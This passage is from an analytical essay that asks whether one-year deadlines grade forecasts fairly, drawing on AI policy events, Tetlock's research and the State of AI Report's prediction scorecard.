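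Trump then acted alone, issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025. The order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws but, as Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) explains, does not cancel any. Under the order, the attorney general had 30 days to create a task force to sue states, and did so in 29. The Federal Trade Commission had 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to issue a statement on when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws. On 1 July its members were only voting to invite comments on a proposed statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The attorney general needed only to sign a memo, whereas the commission had to vote and consult the public.

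The courts have been slower still. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to stop a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms, which was due to take effect on 30 June. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026) reports that a judge delayed enforcement on 27 April at the request of both sides. Colorado's governor signed a replacement on 14 May, before any court had decided whether the original was lawful. The replacement made that ruling unnecessary, so anyone who had forecast its date was predicting an event that was no longer needed.

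xAI also challenged Minnesota's ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs, with support from the Justice Department, as Constantin (2026) reports in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. On 4 September a federal court refused to block the law for the time being. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* gives the main reasons: xAI had waited about three months after the law passed before suing, and it had not shown that the law would do it irreparable harm. The company appealed the same day.

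A year after the order, Congress has still not passed a law that overrides state AI rules. The leading bill may now do less than its industry supporters hoped. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Democrats will control both chambers from January.

In October 2025, the State of AI Report predicted that within a year Trump would issue an order banning state AI legislation and the Supreme Court would find the order unconstitutional. Trump issued an order two months later, but it relied on lawsuits instead of an outright ban. The Supreme Court ruling has not come, so that half of the forecast was too early, if the ruling ever comes. State of AI Report's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* acknowledges that the forecasters knew twelve months was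 short for a suit, a decision, appeals and a Supreme Court judgment. The order's design made the ruling even less likely, because the lawsuits so far have been about whether state laws are valid, and a court can settle that without deciding whether the order is valid.

Forecasts that Congress would fail did better. LawAI, a research institute, judged that the moratorium was unlikely to get into the defence bill and that the wider negotiations would most likely end without a deal. Traders on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, were more divided. In *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?* (2025), some bet that the moratorium would become law, while others argued that Senate rules on budget bills would stop it. The sceptics were right that it would fail, but the Senate removed the clause by an almost unanimous vote, not through a procedural ruling.

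A later Manifold market, *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* (2025), gave a 24% probability in March 2026 that any federal law overriding state AI rules would pass by the deadline. With a month left, that estimate looks too high, but only 13 people had traded, and a single miss would be weak evidence.

### The TikTok deadline

In April 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which gave the Chinese company ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to the US market. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline, and TikTok went offline in the United States for several hours. Trump took office on 20 January and ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He extended the pause in April, in June and twice in September. The sale to a group of mostly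 American investors closed on 22 January 2026, one day before the last extension ran out.

The date in the law was therefore a year too early as a forecast of the sale. Forrester, a market research firm, did better by predicting that TikTok would be neither banned nor sold in the United States in 2025. Forrester's *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2025?* (2025), published while a deal was still under negotiation, judged the prediction right so far. The sale came three weeks after the year ended, so the prediction held. A strict grader could object that the ban legally began on 19 January 2025 and that the app briefly disappeared, so the grade depends on what counts as a ban.

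The sale closed a day before the pause ended, and the EU postponed its rules six days before they were due. xAI asked for an emergency order in Minnesota three days before the ban took effect. People seem to put off hard decisions until a deadline forces them, so policy events may cluster just before deadlines, including extended ones. A forecaster who spreads the probability evenly over the year will miss any such clustering.

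### How often policy questions resolve no

Most proposed laws fail. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in US states in 2025, of which 131 (about 12%) were enacted. CCIA campaigns against a patchwork of state rules, but its count of enacted bills is consistent with Mondaq's figure of more than 100 state AI laws adopted that year. The share is only a rough guide to forecasting questions, because forecasters tend to ask about prominent bills, which may be more likely to pass than the average bill. Some bills that failed in 2025 may also pass later.

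The share of questions that resolve no also depends on their wording. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether the United States would adopt a federal law regulating AI before 1 January 2026, and the question resolved no. Both chambers had already passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which forbids publishing intimate AI-generated images without consent, but it didn't count because it regulates what people publish rather than AI systems themselves. A looser definition would have produced a yes. Forrester's TikTok prediction, by contrast, came true because the firm had predicted that nothing would happen.

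Forecasters can be well calibrated even if 90% of policy questions resolve no. Suppose that 10 of 100 proposed laws pass by their deadlines. A forecaster who gives each law a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated and gets an average Brier score of 0.09 (lower is better). One who gives each law 25% overestimates how fast politicians act and scores 0.1125. One who gives each law 1% is too pessimistic and scores 0.098. All three forecast the same 100 laws, so the 90 noes alone can't show which of them is biased.

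To detect a bias, a researcher needs the probabilities people gave well before the outcome was clear. The RAND crowd's 1% was its last forecast before the question closed, when Congress had almost no time left. The moratorium questions have the same problem. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025) ended at 3%, and Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI moratorium provision* (2025) fell to 0.1%. Forecasters could still update both after the Senate had removed the clause, so these figures mostly reflect that news.

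In September 2025, Metaculus members put the chance of a federal AI regulation bill passing before the end of the year at 5%. No such law passed, the outcome they had considered 95% likely. They also gave a 35% chance that a law, regulation or executive order would require safety checks on AI models before 20 January 2029. Much of the difference presumably comes from the three extra years, but the second question also includes action without Congress.

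These questions give no sign that forecasting crowds greatly overestimate how fast legislators act, but they are too few to rule out a smaller bias. Checking for one would require testing calibration on hundreds of policy questions, using the probabilities from a fixed time before each deadline, such as six months. The test should separate questions that need several bodies to agree from those that one official can settle, because errors in opposite directions could otherwise cancel out.

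### Official dates and independent forecasts

Governments seem to set their own deadlines too early when several bodies have to finish their work first. The high-risk duties, the TikTok sale and the Federal Trade Commission's statement all fit this pattern. But the first two are well known partly because their deadlines slipped. The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and deepfakes kept their original dates and attracted less attention, so the famous cases probably make the pattern look stronger than it is.

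Errors in independent policy forecasts are more scattered than consistently early or late. The same prediction about Trump and the Supreme Court anticipated the order but expected the ruling too soon. Forecasters who expected no federal law in 2025 were right, but anyone who also expected no executive action would have missed the December order. Errors can also be larger than in most technology forecasts, because one decision can bring an event forward by years or cancel it.

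A start date can change even after it becomes law. The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems now legally start on 2 December 2027, and the regulation requires the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in time. A forecaster should still put the probability that the duties will apply on that day below 100%, because the previous start date was also law until six days before it arrived.

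## The case for holding forecasters to the deadline

In 2018 the State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. A year later it graded the prediction a miss. By 2022 chips were at the centre of export controls, but the report left the grade unchanged. It also graded as a miss its 2023 prediction that somebody would spend more than $1 billion training a single AI model, and it says that this prediction also came true later.

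The forecasters accept that their misses have been more about timing than direction. They defend the one-year deadline anyway, because "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". The 2018 report predicted that the chip dispute would come within a year, and some readers may have planned for it. On this strict view, the forecasters shouldn't get credit for the much weaker claim that it would come some day.

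### "Off on timing"

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied what experts say when their forecasts fail. His interest began in the 1980s, when he watched political advisers explain away their wrong predictions about the Soviet Union. In *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (2007), he recalled that conservatives had been sure the Soviet Union was permanent, liberals had been sure President Reagan was a dangerous idiot, and neither side seemed to learn from being wrong.

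Tetlock then spent almost twenty years collecting forecasts from 284 experts in political science, economics, history and journalism. They typically had a doctorate and about 12 years' experience, according to Collins's *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*. A question usually offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the expert divided the probability among them. The experts made about 28,000 forecasts. Scientific American gives the number as 82,361, presumably because it counts each of the three probabilities separately. On average, the experts barely beat someone who gave every outcome one chance in three.

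LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's 2005 book about the study, lists seven explanations experts gave when their forecasts were wrong: the question was a faulty test, an outside shock intervened, the event nearly happened, the forecast was right but the timing was off, nobody could have predicted the outcome, the error was on the safe side, or it was bad luck. The book's first chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, gives an example from 2004. Supporters of the invasion of Iraq had predicted that weapons of mass destruction would be found, and when none were, some told critics to be patient.

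Many experts asked Tetlock not to hold a near miss against them, but Collins reports that almost none wanted to excuse a rival whose prediction had nearly come true. This double standard concerns the excuse that an event almost happened, not the excuse that it still will. Experts probably treat the two alike, since both let a forecaster claim credit for something that hasn't occurred.

Such excuses can also keep people from learning. Tetlock compared how far the experts changed their minds with how far they should have under Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of a theory. If the theory is right, a certain government has a 90% chance of falling within a year, and if it is wrong, a 30% chance. The government survives the year. The expert's confidence in the theory should then drop to

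$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.36.$$

Tetlock divided experts into foxes, who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories, and hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea. After a wrong forecast, foxes made 59% of the change in belief that the theorem required, and hedgehogs made 19%. In this example, a fox would still be 54% sure of the theory and a hedgehog 72%. But after a correct forecast, hedgehogs made 80% of the required change.

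The same arithmetic shows when "off on timing" is a fair excuse. Suppose the expert had given the government only a 40% chance of falling within the year if the theory was right, and 10% if it was wrong. The government's survival would lower confidence in the theory only to 73%. Forecasters can reasonably still expect an event after the deadline passes if they put much of their probability on later dates from the start, but an expert who was 90% sure it would happen this year can't claim afterwards to have meant the next decade.

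### Given enough time

A prediction with no deadline can almost never fail, because the event could still happen later. An event with a 2% chance of happening in any given year has an 18% chance of happening within ten years, 64% within fifty, and 87% within a hundred. A forecaster who predicts many unlikely events and waits long enough will be right about most of them.

A panel that the CIA convened in 1997 concluded that North Korea's government was likely to collapse within five years, as De Palma (2006) recounts in *Overconfidence Biases*. By 2002 anyone could see that it had not collapsed. If the panel had set no deadline, its members could still claim almost thirty years later that the collapse was coming.

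The summary of Tetlock's 2007 talk lists "Dow 36,000" among the hedgehogs' wrong predictions. This was the forecast, made during the share boom of the late 1990s, that the Dow Jones index would soon reach that level. The index passed 36,000 in November 2021. But share prices tend to rise over the decades, so the index will eventually pass almost any level somebody names. The forecast was wrong because it claimed this would happen soon.

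A prediction that comes true late is also poor evidence of skill. If the chance of a stock-market crash is 10% a year, a commentator who predicts one every January will be right about one time in ten under one-year deadlines. Without deadlines, a single crash makes all the earlier predictions true. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* describes research by Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, who argue that correctly predicting an extreme event may even be a sign of poor judgment. People who overreact to what they see make more extreme predictions, so they are more likely to predict a rare event correctly.

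Some of Tetlock's hedgehogs complained that his questions ended too soon and that long-term trends would prove them right. Collins relays the reply that the hedgehogs held opposing views about where the world was heading, so waiting longer could have vindicated only a few of them.

These are good reasons to set a deadline, but they don't favour a short one. The State of AI Report's chip prediction could still have failed if its deadline had been 2022. The report uses twelve months because it is published once a year. A short deadline does let readers find out sooner whom to trust, and LeCompte reports that the people who did better on Tetlock's short-term questions also did better on the long-term ones. One-year predictions may therefore identify good forecasters fairly well, but they can't show how far off those forecasters' ten-year dates will be.

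### The cost of acting too soon

Don Norman, a design writer and former Apple vice president, thinks a prediction with the wrong date has no practical value. In his essay *Predicting too early is as bad as not predicting at all*, he recalls that when Apple launched one of the first digital cameras in the 1990s, he was convinced it was the future. The camera failed and Apple withdrew it. In 1998 he predicted that digital cameras would dominate photography, which by his account took another ten years. He also advised the company behind the first digital picture frame, when flat screens were expensive and homes had dial-up internet. The company failed before such frames became common.

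Norman's distant predictions were also often wrong about the form of a product. In 1998 he expected wall displays for weather and traffic and a dedicated appliance for the internet. He did not foresee smartphones, which people ended up using for both. A regulator who acted on his forecast would have written rules for wall displays instead of smartphones.

These stories show that timing matters, but not that every delay is equally harmful. An investor might buy a stake in a company, expecting it to be worth five times as much in five years, when the company's product arrives.

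| When the product arrives | Investor's return per year | Grade at the five-year deadline |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 38% | Hit |
| One month late | 37% | Miss |
| One year late | 31% | Miss |
| Ten years late | 11% | Miss |
| Never | Everything lost | Miss |

A month's delay hardly matters to this investor, and a year's is a disappointment. The table applies only if the company survives the wait. If its cash runs out after six years, a ten-year delay costs the investor as much as total failure, as it did for the makers of the picture frame. The strict grade matches the investor's loss only if the company's cash runs out at the deadline.

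"Worthless" is also too strong for Norman's camera forecast. It was useless to a company launching a camera in 1998, but it would have helped a film manufacturer deciding that year whether to build a factory meant to last thirty years, even though the date was wrong by ten years.

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, because AI would obviously outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. After medical school, a radiologist needs a preliminary year, four years of residency and one or two years of further training, according to a radiology resident writing in The New Republic in 2024. If hospitals had stopped training radiologists in 2016 and resumed in 2026, the next new ones would have been ready in about 2032.

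Radiologists are already in short supply without any such pause. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that American employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs in May 2026, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. According to The Decoder, patient care could have suffered severely if the profession had followed Hinton's advice. Most hospitals ignored it, and the Mayo Clinic has increased its radiology staff by 55% since the forecast. But the resident knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

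Hinton gave the defence that Tetlock had catalogued. He told the reporter Steve Lohr by email that he had been wrong on timing but not on direction, and that he should have made clear he meant only the analysis of images (Lohr 2025, *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*). AI has spread in radiology, which accounts for about three quarters of the medical AI tools that American regulators have approved. But his advice to stop training radiologists was about jobs, and he was wrong about their direction too. The number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% in ten years. Their caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools made scans faster and cheaper to produce. Radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and carry out procedures, and the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician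 makes the final reading.

Hinton's forecast mistook one task for the whole job, so a later date would not have fixed it. In 2023 he nevertheless gave AI another 10 or 15 years to match radiologists, and the resident complains that predictions like this can always be updated. A strict grader would have recorded a miss in 2021, or in 2026 on the longer reading, and treated the new date as a new forecast. That approach seems right. But the case also counts against a one-year window, because deciding how many radiologists to train requires a forecast at least six or seven years ahead. Grading Hinton after twelve months would not have helped medical schools make that decision.

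### Extending the deadline for friends

Suppose two columnists each make ten predictions, of which four come true on time, three come true late and three never come true. A grader who counts late predictions as correct for a friend but not for an opponent will give the friend 70% and the opponent 40%.

An honest grader can still favour one side. LeCompte reports that Tetlock's experts readily accepted new evidence that fitted their views and found fault with evidence that didn't. Someone who feels that a friend was mostly right will look up what happened in the months after the deadline, and may never think of doing the same for an opponent. Grading one's own forecasts is riskier still. Tetlock blamed part of the deadlock in political debate on each side's insistence on scoring itself. The State of AI Report, which is also self-graded, tells readers to treat its "partial" grades with suspicion.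 A fixed deadline removes one judgement that self-graders could make in their own favour.

Favouritism is a reason to take the choice away from graders, but a rule that everyone knows in advance could still give some credit to predictions that come true late, and it would leave graders no more freedom than a strict cut-off does. Tetlock tested a version of this on his own data by giving all forecasters partial credit for what the experts called near misses. The credit helped hedgehogs, the worse forecasters, more than foxes because hedgehogs had more misses to excuse, but they caught up only when the credit was implausibly large.

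Defenders of the strict rule can reply that any graded credit invites haggling. Tetlock expected the losers in his study to say that his scoring gave too little credit to forecasts that were right in some deeper sense. At a deadline, a grader has to settle only whether the event has happened. To give credit for lateness, the grader must keep the case open, decide when the event happened and decide whether it is still the event the forecaster described. The 2018 chip prediction, for example, was about access to Taiwanese and South Korean firms becoming part of a trade war. The forecasters can argue that the system of export controls they point to in 2022, which centred on chips, is the same development, but a critic can disagree.

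Forecasters can still dispute their grades under a hard deadline. When one day separates full credit from none, they have good reason to argue about the exact day and wording, as they could about whether TikTok's few hours offline in January 2025 amounted to a ban. If credit fell gradually, a disagreement over a week would hardly change the grade. But the strict rule does limit the argument to what had happened by a known date, whereas forecasters who can get credit for late arrivals can argue for it again every year.

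## The case that a one-year window misgrades predictions

In October 2024 the State of AI Report predicted that an open-source model would surpass OpenAI's o1 on a range of reasoning tests. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so within three months, according to the State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right*. Two years earlier, the report had predicted that a prominent chip start-up would close or sell itself for less than half its latest valuation. One apparently sold for that little nine months after the deadline. The first event came about nine months before its deadline and the second about nine months after, so the first prediction counts as a hit and the second as a miss.

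A deadline penalises a forecast only for being too early. Even if forecasters err equally in both directions, the only timing errors among their misses will be predicted dates that were too early. When the State of AI Report's forecasters reviewed their misses, they found that the common problem was "Timing, more than direction". They could hardly have found predicted dates that were too late, because their scorecard counts those as hits.

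### Two forecasters with the same score

Suppose a forecaster predicts developments that each have a median wait of 18 months, and that the chance of arrival never changes from one month to the next. The share that has come true after $t$ months is

$$1 - 2^{-t/18}.$$

Of every 100 of these predictions, 37 come true within a year. The other 63 count as misses at the deadline, but 23 of them come true in the second year and another 15 in the third.

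Half of a second forecaster's predicted developments arrive, after a median of six months, and the other half never happen. After one year, the two forecasters have almost identical scores.

| Months since the forecast | Every event has a median wait of 18 months | Half have a median wait of 6 months, half never happen |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 37% | 38% |
| 24 | 60% | 47% |
| 36 | 75% | 49% |

A grader who stops at month 12 can't distinguish a forecaster who understands where the technology is going but expects it to arrive too soon from one who has a good sense of timing but often backs things that don't work. Someone planning ten years ahead should prefer the first, though someone planning for next spring might prefer the second.

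A defender of strict deadlines can rightly reply that the first forecaster deserved the low score, because anyone who expects an event to take 18 months should not state flatly that it will happen within 12. The score is fair for a claim about the coming year, but it is a mistake to treat it as a measure of how well somebody understands AI.

### The safety of predicting no change

In the first forecaster's world, a sceptic who predicts that each development will not happen within the year is right 63% of the time. With a three-year window, the sceptic is right only 25% of the time. A short window can therefore make the sceptic look like a better forecaster than someone who knows what is coming.

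The State of AI Report says that predicting nothing unusual would score well without telling readers anything, and it mostly avoids such predictions. Five of its 69 graded predictions said that something would not happen or would stay much the same. Four of these were hits: self-driving cars would remain largely in research and development, Nvidia would not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm, global AI governance would make limited progress, and challengers would not dent Nvidia's position. The fifth, that deep learning would continue to dominate discussion, was graded a partial. Of the other 64 predictions, 29 (45%) were hits.

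Extra time can turn such hits into misses. The self-driving prediction dates from 2019. *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions* (Toews, 2025) reports that by October 2025 Waymo had 24% of the ride-hailing market in San Francisco and 16% in Phoenix. (The prediction also said that no company would drive more than 15 million miles in 2019, and later events can't change whether that part was correct.) The Arm prediction was a hit in October 2021, while the sale was still pending. It stayed correct because the companies abandoned the deal four months later. If regulators had approved the sale instead, the prediction would have been a hit only because the sale was slow. Anyone who wants to regrade predictions that came true late should regrade these hits too.

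### The record by year and topic

The State of AI Report has graded 69 predictions from its 2018 to 2025 editions, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its hit rate is 48%, or 57% if partial hits get half credit.

| Edition | Score with half credit | Hits | Partials | Misses | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44% | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2019 | 75% | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2020 | 69% | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
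| 2021 | 50% | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 2022 | 61% | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2023 | 60% | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 2024 | 60% | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 2025 | 45% | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10 |

With so few predictions a year, one changed verdict moves the score by 10 to 17 points. The highest-scoring year, 2019, also had the longest window. That edition came out in late June and the next one on 1 October 2020, according to the dates in Benaich's *State of AI Report* archive, so its six predictions had 15 months to come true. For events with a median wait of 18 months, the extra three months would raise the expected hit rate from 37% to 44%. Six predictions are too few to tell whether the longer window raised the score.

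The 2025 edition scored poorly, although its predictions had not looked daring. *The Year AI Went Industrial*, a review of that edition, said they "mostly seem like matters of course." The prediction it gave as an example, that AI agents would account for more than 5% of a major retailer's online sales, had not come true a year later.

The report's own breakdown by topic stops at the 2024 edition and omits two topics with one prediction each. Adding those and the ten newest verdicts from the State of AI Report scorecard gives these totals:

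| Topic | Graded | Hits | Partials | Misses | Score with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 18 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 64% |
| Industry | 11 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 68% |
| Hardware | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 44% |
| Policy | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 64% |
| Geopolitics | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 43% |
| Media | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Safety | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 63% |
| Investment | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 38% |
| Biology | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
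| Talent | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Tools | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

The forecasters conclude that they predict technology and its builders better than dealmakers and governments. The figures tend to support this, but most of the samples are tiny. If one investment miss had been a hit, that topic's score would have risen from 38% to 63%, almost as high as research.

### What became of the 23 misses

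The chip start-up that sold cheaply was the British company Graphcore. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, bought it in July 2024, reportedly for just over $600 million, down from a peak valuation of $2.8 billion in 2020 (Semafor's *SoftBank acquires UK chipmaker Graphcore as it pushes into AI* (2024)). Neither company had confirmed the price. If it is right, the sale fulfilled the 2022 prediction nine months late.

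The same sale bears on a second miss. In 2021 the forecasters predicted a wave of takeovers among AI chip companies, with a large technology company or chipmaker buying at least one of Graphcore, Cerebras, SambaNova, Groq and Mythic. SoftBank's purchase arguably met the requirement for at least one takeover, 21 months late, but it did not amount to a wave. Later deals don't settle whether the prediction came true. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired some of its executives. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Reaches Technology Licensing Deal With Startup Groq* (2025) reports that Groq would continue as an independent company, while Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Groq deal* (2025) notes that CNBC had called the transaction a $20 billion acquisition. Intel discussed buying SambaNova, but the talks ended and the two signed a commercial agreement instead, according to CRN's *Intel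 Inks ‘Multiyear’ AI Inference Deal With SambaNova After Acquisition Talks End*. The State of AI Report's forecasters still say the predicted consolidation "never closed".

The forecasters also predicted in 2021 that ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking equipment, would reach a market value of $500 billion. It was worth about $165 billion when they graded the prediction in October 2022. It first passed $500 billion on 15 January 2026, after its customer TSMC announced a larger spending plan than analysts had expected (Reuters' *ASML tops $500 billion market cap as TSMC plans to spend more* (2026)). ASML indisputably passed the threshold, but like the Dow reaching 36,000, this is weak evidence of foresight, because successful companies tend to become more valuable over time.

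The 2018 prediction that a drug discovered with machine learning would produce positive trial results is harder to date. *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) lists two medicines from AI-focused companies that are recruiting patients for Phase 3, the last and largest stage of testing before approval: Insilico's rentosertib for a disease that scars the lungs, and Generate:Biomedicines' GB-0895 for severe asthma. Companies seldom pay for Phase 3 unless smaller trials looked promising, so the prediction has probably come true, at least for rentosertib. If the forecasters meant proof that a drug works, the prediction has not yet come true.

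Another 2021 prediction was that Anthropic would publish work on the level of GPT or AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and so become a "third pole" of AI research. The grade a year later was "Not yet". Benaich now describes a three-way race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which fits the "third pole" claim. The publication claim is harder to date because the forecasters set no test for what counts as work on that level.

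The most disputed case is the 2023 prediction that somebody would spend more than $1 billion training a single model by October 2024. Three months before the deadline, Amodei said that some models then in training cost "more like a billion" dollars (Shibu, 2024). In a later interview, he guessed that current training runs cost around a billion, according to the Marketing AI Institute. By his figures, the prediction came true within months of the deadline, or perhaps just before it. But in Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, which Poleg charts in *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive known run cost only hundreds of millions.

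The two may cover different costs. Epoch AI's estimates spread the price of the chips over their working life and add energy costs but leave out staff. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI put research staff at 29 to 49% of the full cost of developing a model. At those shares, a model that cost $600 million in hardware and energy would cost about $850 million to $1.2 billion in total. Companies also reveal little. The AI Futures Project guessed that no company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but said its uncertainty was extremely wide.

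Two misses were wrong about more than the date. The 2024 *State of AI Report* predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off because companies would struggle to find customers. Investment roughly doubled to $3 billion, and the valuation of one company, Figure, rose from $2.6 billion to $39 billion in 19 months (State of AI Report's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids*). If funding collapses in 2028, the forecast may look early, but an investor who followed it would have missed Figure's fifteenfold gain. The same edition predicted that Apple's research would drive the spread of AI on personal devices. Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report* site says this forecast got the trend right but the company wrong, and notes that Apple ended up paying Google about $1 billion a year for its Gemini models.

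| Verdict | Prediction (edition) | Later outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Came true later | Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers become part of the US–China trade war (2018) | By 2022, about three years late | State of AI Report |
| Came true later | A chip start-up closes or sells for under half its valuation (2022) | July 2024, nine months late | Semafor |
| Came true later | ASML is worth $500 billion (2021) | January 2026, 39 months late | Reuters |
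| Arguably came true later | A wave of AI chip takeovers (2021) | One sale in July 2024, 21 months late | Semafor |
| Arguably came true later | A drug found with machine learning succeeds in trials (2018) | Probably by October 2026 | Benaich |
| Arguably came true later | Anthropic becomes a third pole of AI research (2021) | By late 2026 | Benaich |
| Arguably came true later | More than $1 billion for one training run (2023) | Sources conflict | Marketing AI Institute, Poleg |
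| Never did | Humanoid investment trails off (2024) | It doubled | State of AI Report |
| Never did | Apple's research drives on-device AI (2024) | Other companies led | Air Street Capital |
| Cannot be judged: too recent | AI agents' share of a retailer's sales; a generative game tops Twitch; "AI neutrality" as a foreign-policy doctrine (all 2025) | Deadline passed in October 2026 | State of AI Report |
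| Cannot be judged: loose wording | A "break-out" game built on generative AI (2024); self-improving agents "crush" a complex environment (2023); debt funds "replace" equity for computing (2023); a "major breakthrough" by Facebook in 3D vision (2020); a "substantial change" in an AI company's governance (2019) | Depends on the reader | State of AI Report |
| Cannot be judged: no established later date | A 10-billion-parameter DeepMind model (2022); a politician backs biosafety-style rules for AI labs (2022); the JAX framework's share of new code projects (2021); funding of Chinese and European defence start-ups (2020); $5 billion of European takeovers (2018); a government blocks a takeover (2018) | Unclear | State of AI Report |

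Of the nine misses with a known or arguable outcome, seven came true late and two were wrong in some other way. That supports the forecasters' claim about timing, but the other 14 misses could change that conclusion. Predictions that come true late are also easier to find than those that never do, because news outlets report a takeover or a record share price but not a doctrine that no country ever adopts.

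### The hit rate with more time

Extending every deadline changes the overall hit rate less than the constant-rate example suggests. The cautious column below adds only the three clear late arrivals. The generous column also adds the arguable cases and a prediction about the 2026 midterm elections that was graded partial at the deadline.

| Time allowed after the deadline | Cautious count | Generous count |
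|---|---|---|
| None | 33 hits (48%) | 33 hits (48%) |
| One year | 34 hits (49%) | 36 hits (52%) |
| Three years | 35 hits (51%) | 38 hits (55%) |
| Until December 2026 | 36 hits (52%) | 41 hits (59%) |

ASML passed $500 billion three months after the three-year extension ended, so a longer window can still exclude a prediction that comes true shortly after it closes. The chip trade prediction is also close to the cutoff. Three extra years would have ended in June 2022, and the cautious count depends on reading "by 2022" as before then.

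If every prediction had the same constant yearly chance of coming true, a 48% hit rate in the first year would have grown to 73% after the second year and 93% after the fourth. The record looks more like the second forecaster's, whose developments mostly arrived quickly or not at all. Some of the 14 unjudged misses may have come true without anyone recording it, so the gain from extra time could be larger than recorded.

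Recent misses have also had less time to come true. The three from the 2025 edition are two months past their deadline, and those from 2024 are 14 months past theirs. Only the 39 predictions from the first five editions have had three full extra years. Their hit rate was 54% at the original deadlines, and three more years raise it to 59% on the cautious count or 62% on the generous one. This is a fairer estimate of the effect of extra time, although more than a third of the predictions are still not full hits.

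### Hits that a strict grader would refuse

Rechecking only the misses would favour the forecasters, because at least five of their 33 hits depend on a generous reading of the State of AI Report scorecard.

In 2021 they predicted that small image-recognition models would match the best score on a standard test, 90.88%, with a tenth of the record holder's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They graded this as a hit because Google's MaxViT scored 89.53%. The prediction failed on both figures, since MaxViT scored below the record and had 475 million parameters, about a fifth of the record holder's 2.44 billion.

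They counted their 2020 prediction of the first model with 10 trillion parameters as a hit because Microsoft demonstrated that it could train models of up to 32 trillion, though this was a demonstration of a training method rather than a finished model. Another hit was the prediction that agents would surpass human performance in rich game worlds by using a new kind of model, but the only evidence given was two projects that "make progress in this direction". A third was that an AI-generated song would enter the top ten of the main American chart or Spotify's hits of the year. The evidence was one song that "already did this", with no chart position given, and another that reached number 27 in Germany.

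In the last case, the forecasters predicted in their 2023 edition that a large AI company would buy a maker of chips for running AI models. A year later they broadened "acquires" to "acquires or builds" and counted the prediction as correct, citing companies that were designing their own chips and reports that Altman was raising money. They state in their published rules that they never edit the original wording.

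Without those five hits, 28 remain, or 41%. Counting the three clear late arrivals as hits raises the rate to 45%, which is still below the official figure. Counting all eight from the generous count instead raises it to 52%. Lenient grading has therefore raised the forecasters' score about as much as the one-year deadline has lowered it.

The graders also haven't applied the one-year deadline consistently. In 2024 they gave a partial to the prediction that a generative AI company would face an investigation over misuse in that year's US election, explaining, "Not yet, but there's still time". In the same round they marked the prediction of a billion-dollar training run as a miss and wrote that they would give it another year. By their account neither event had happened, but the election prediction earned half a point.

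### An election 26 days after the grade

In October 2025 the forecasters predicted that local opposition to data centres would sweep the United States and sway certain midterm and governors' elections in 2026. They published their verdict on 8 October 2026, before the elections on 3 November. They graded the prediction a partial because the opposition had clearly grown but its effect on the results was still unknown. The prediction could not have earned a full hit, because the report was due before the elections took place.

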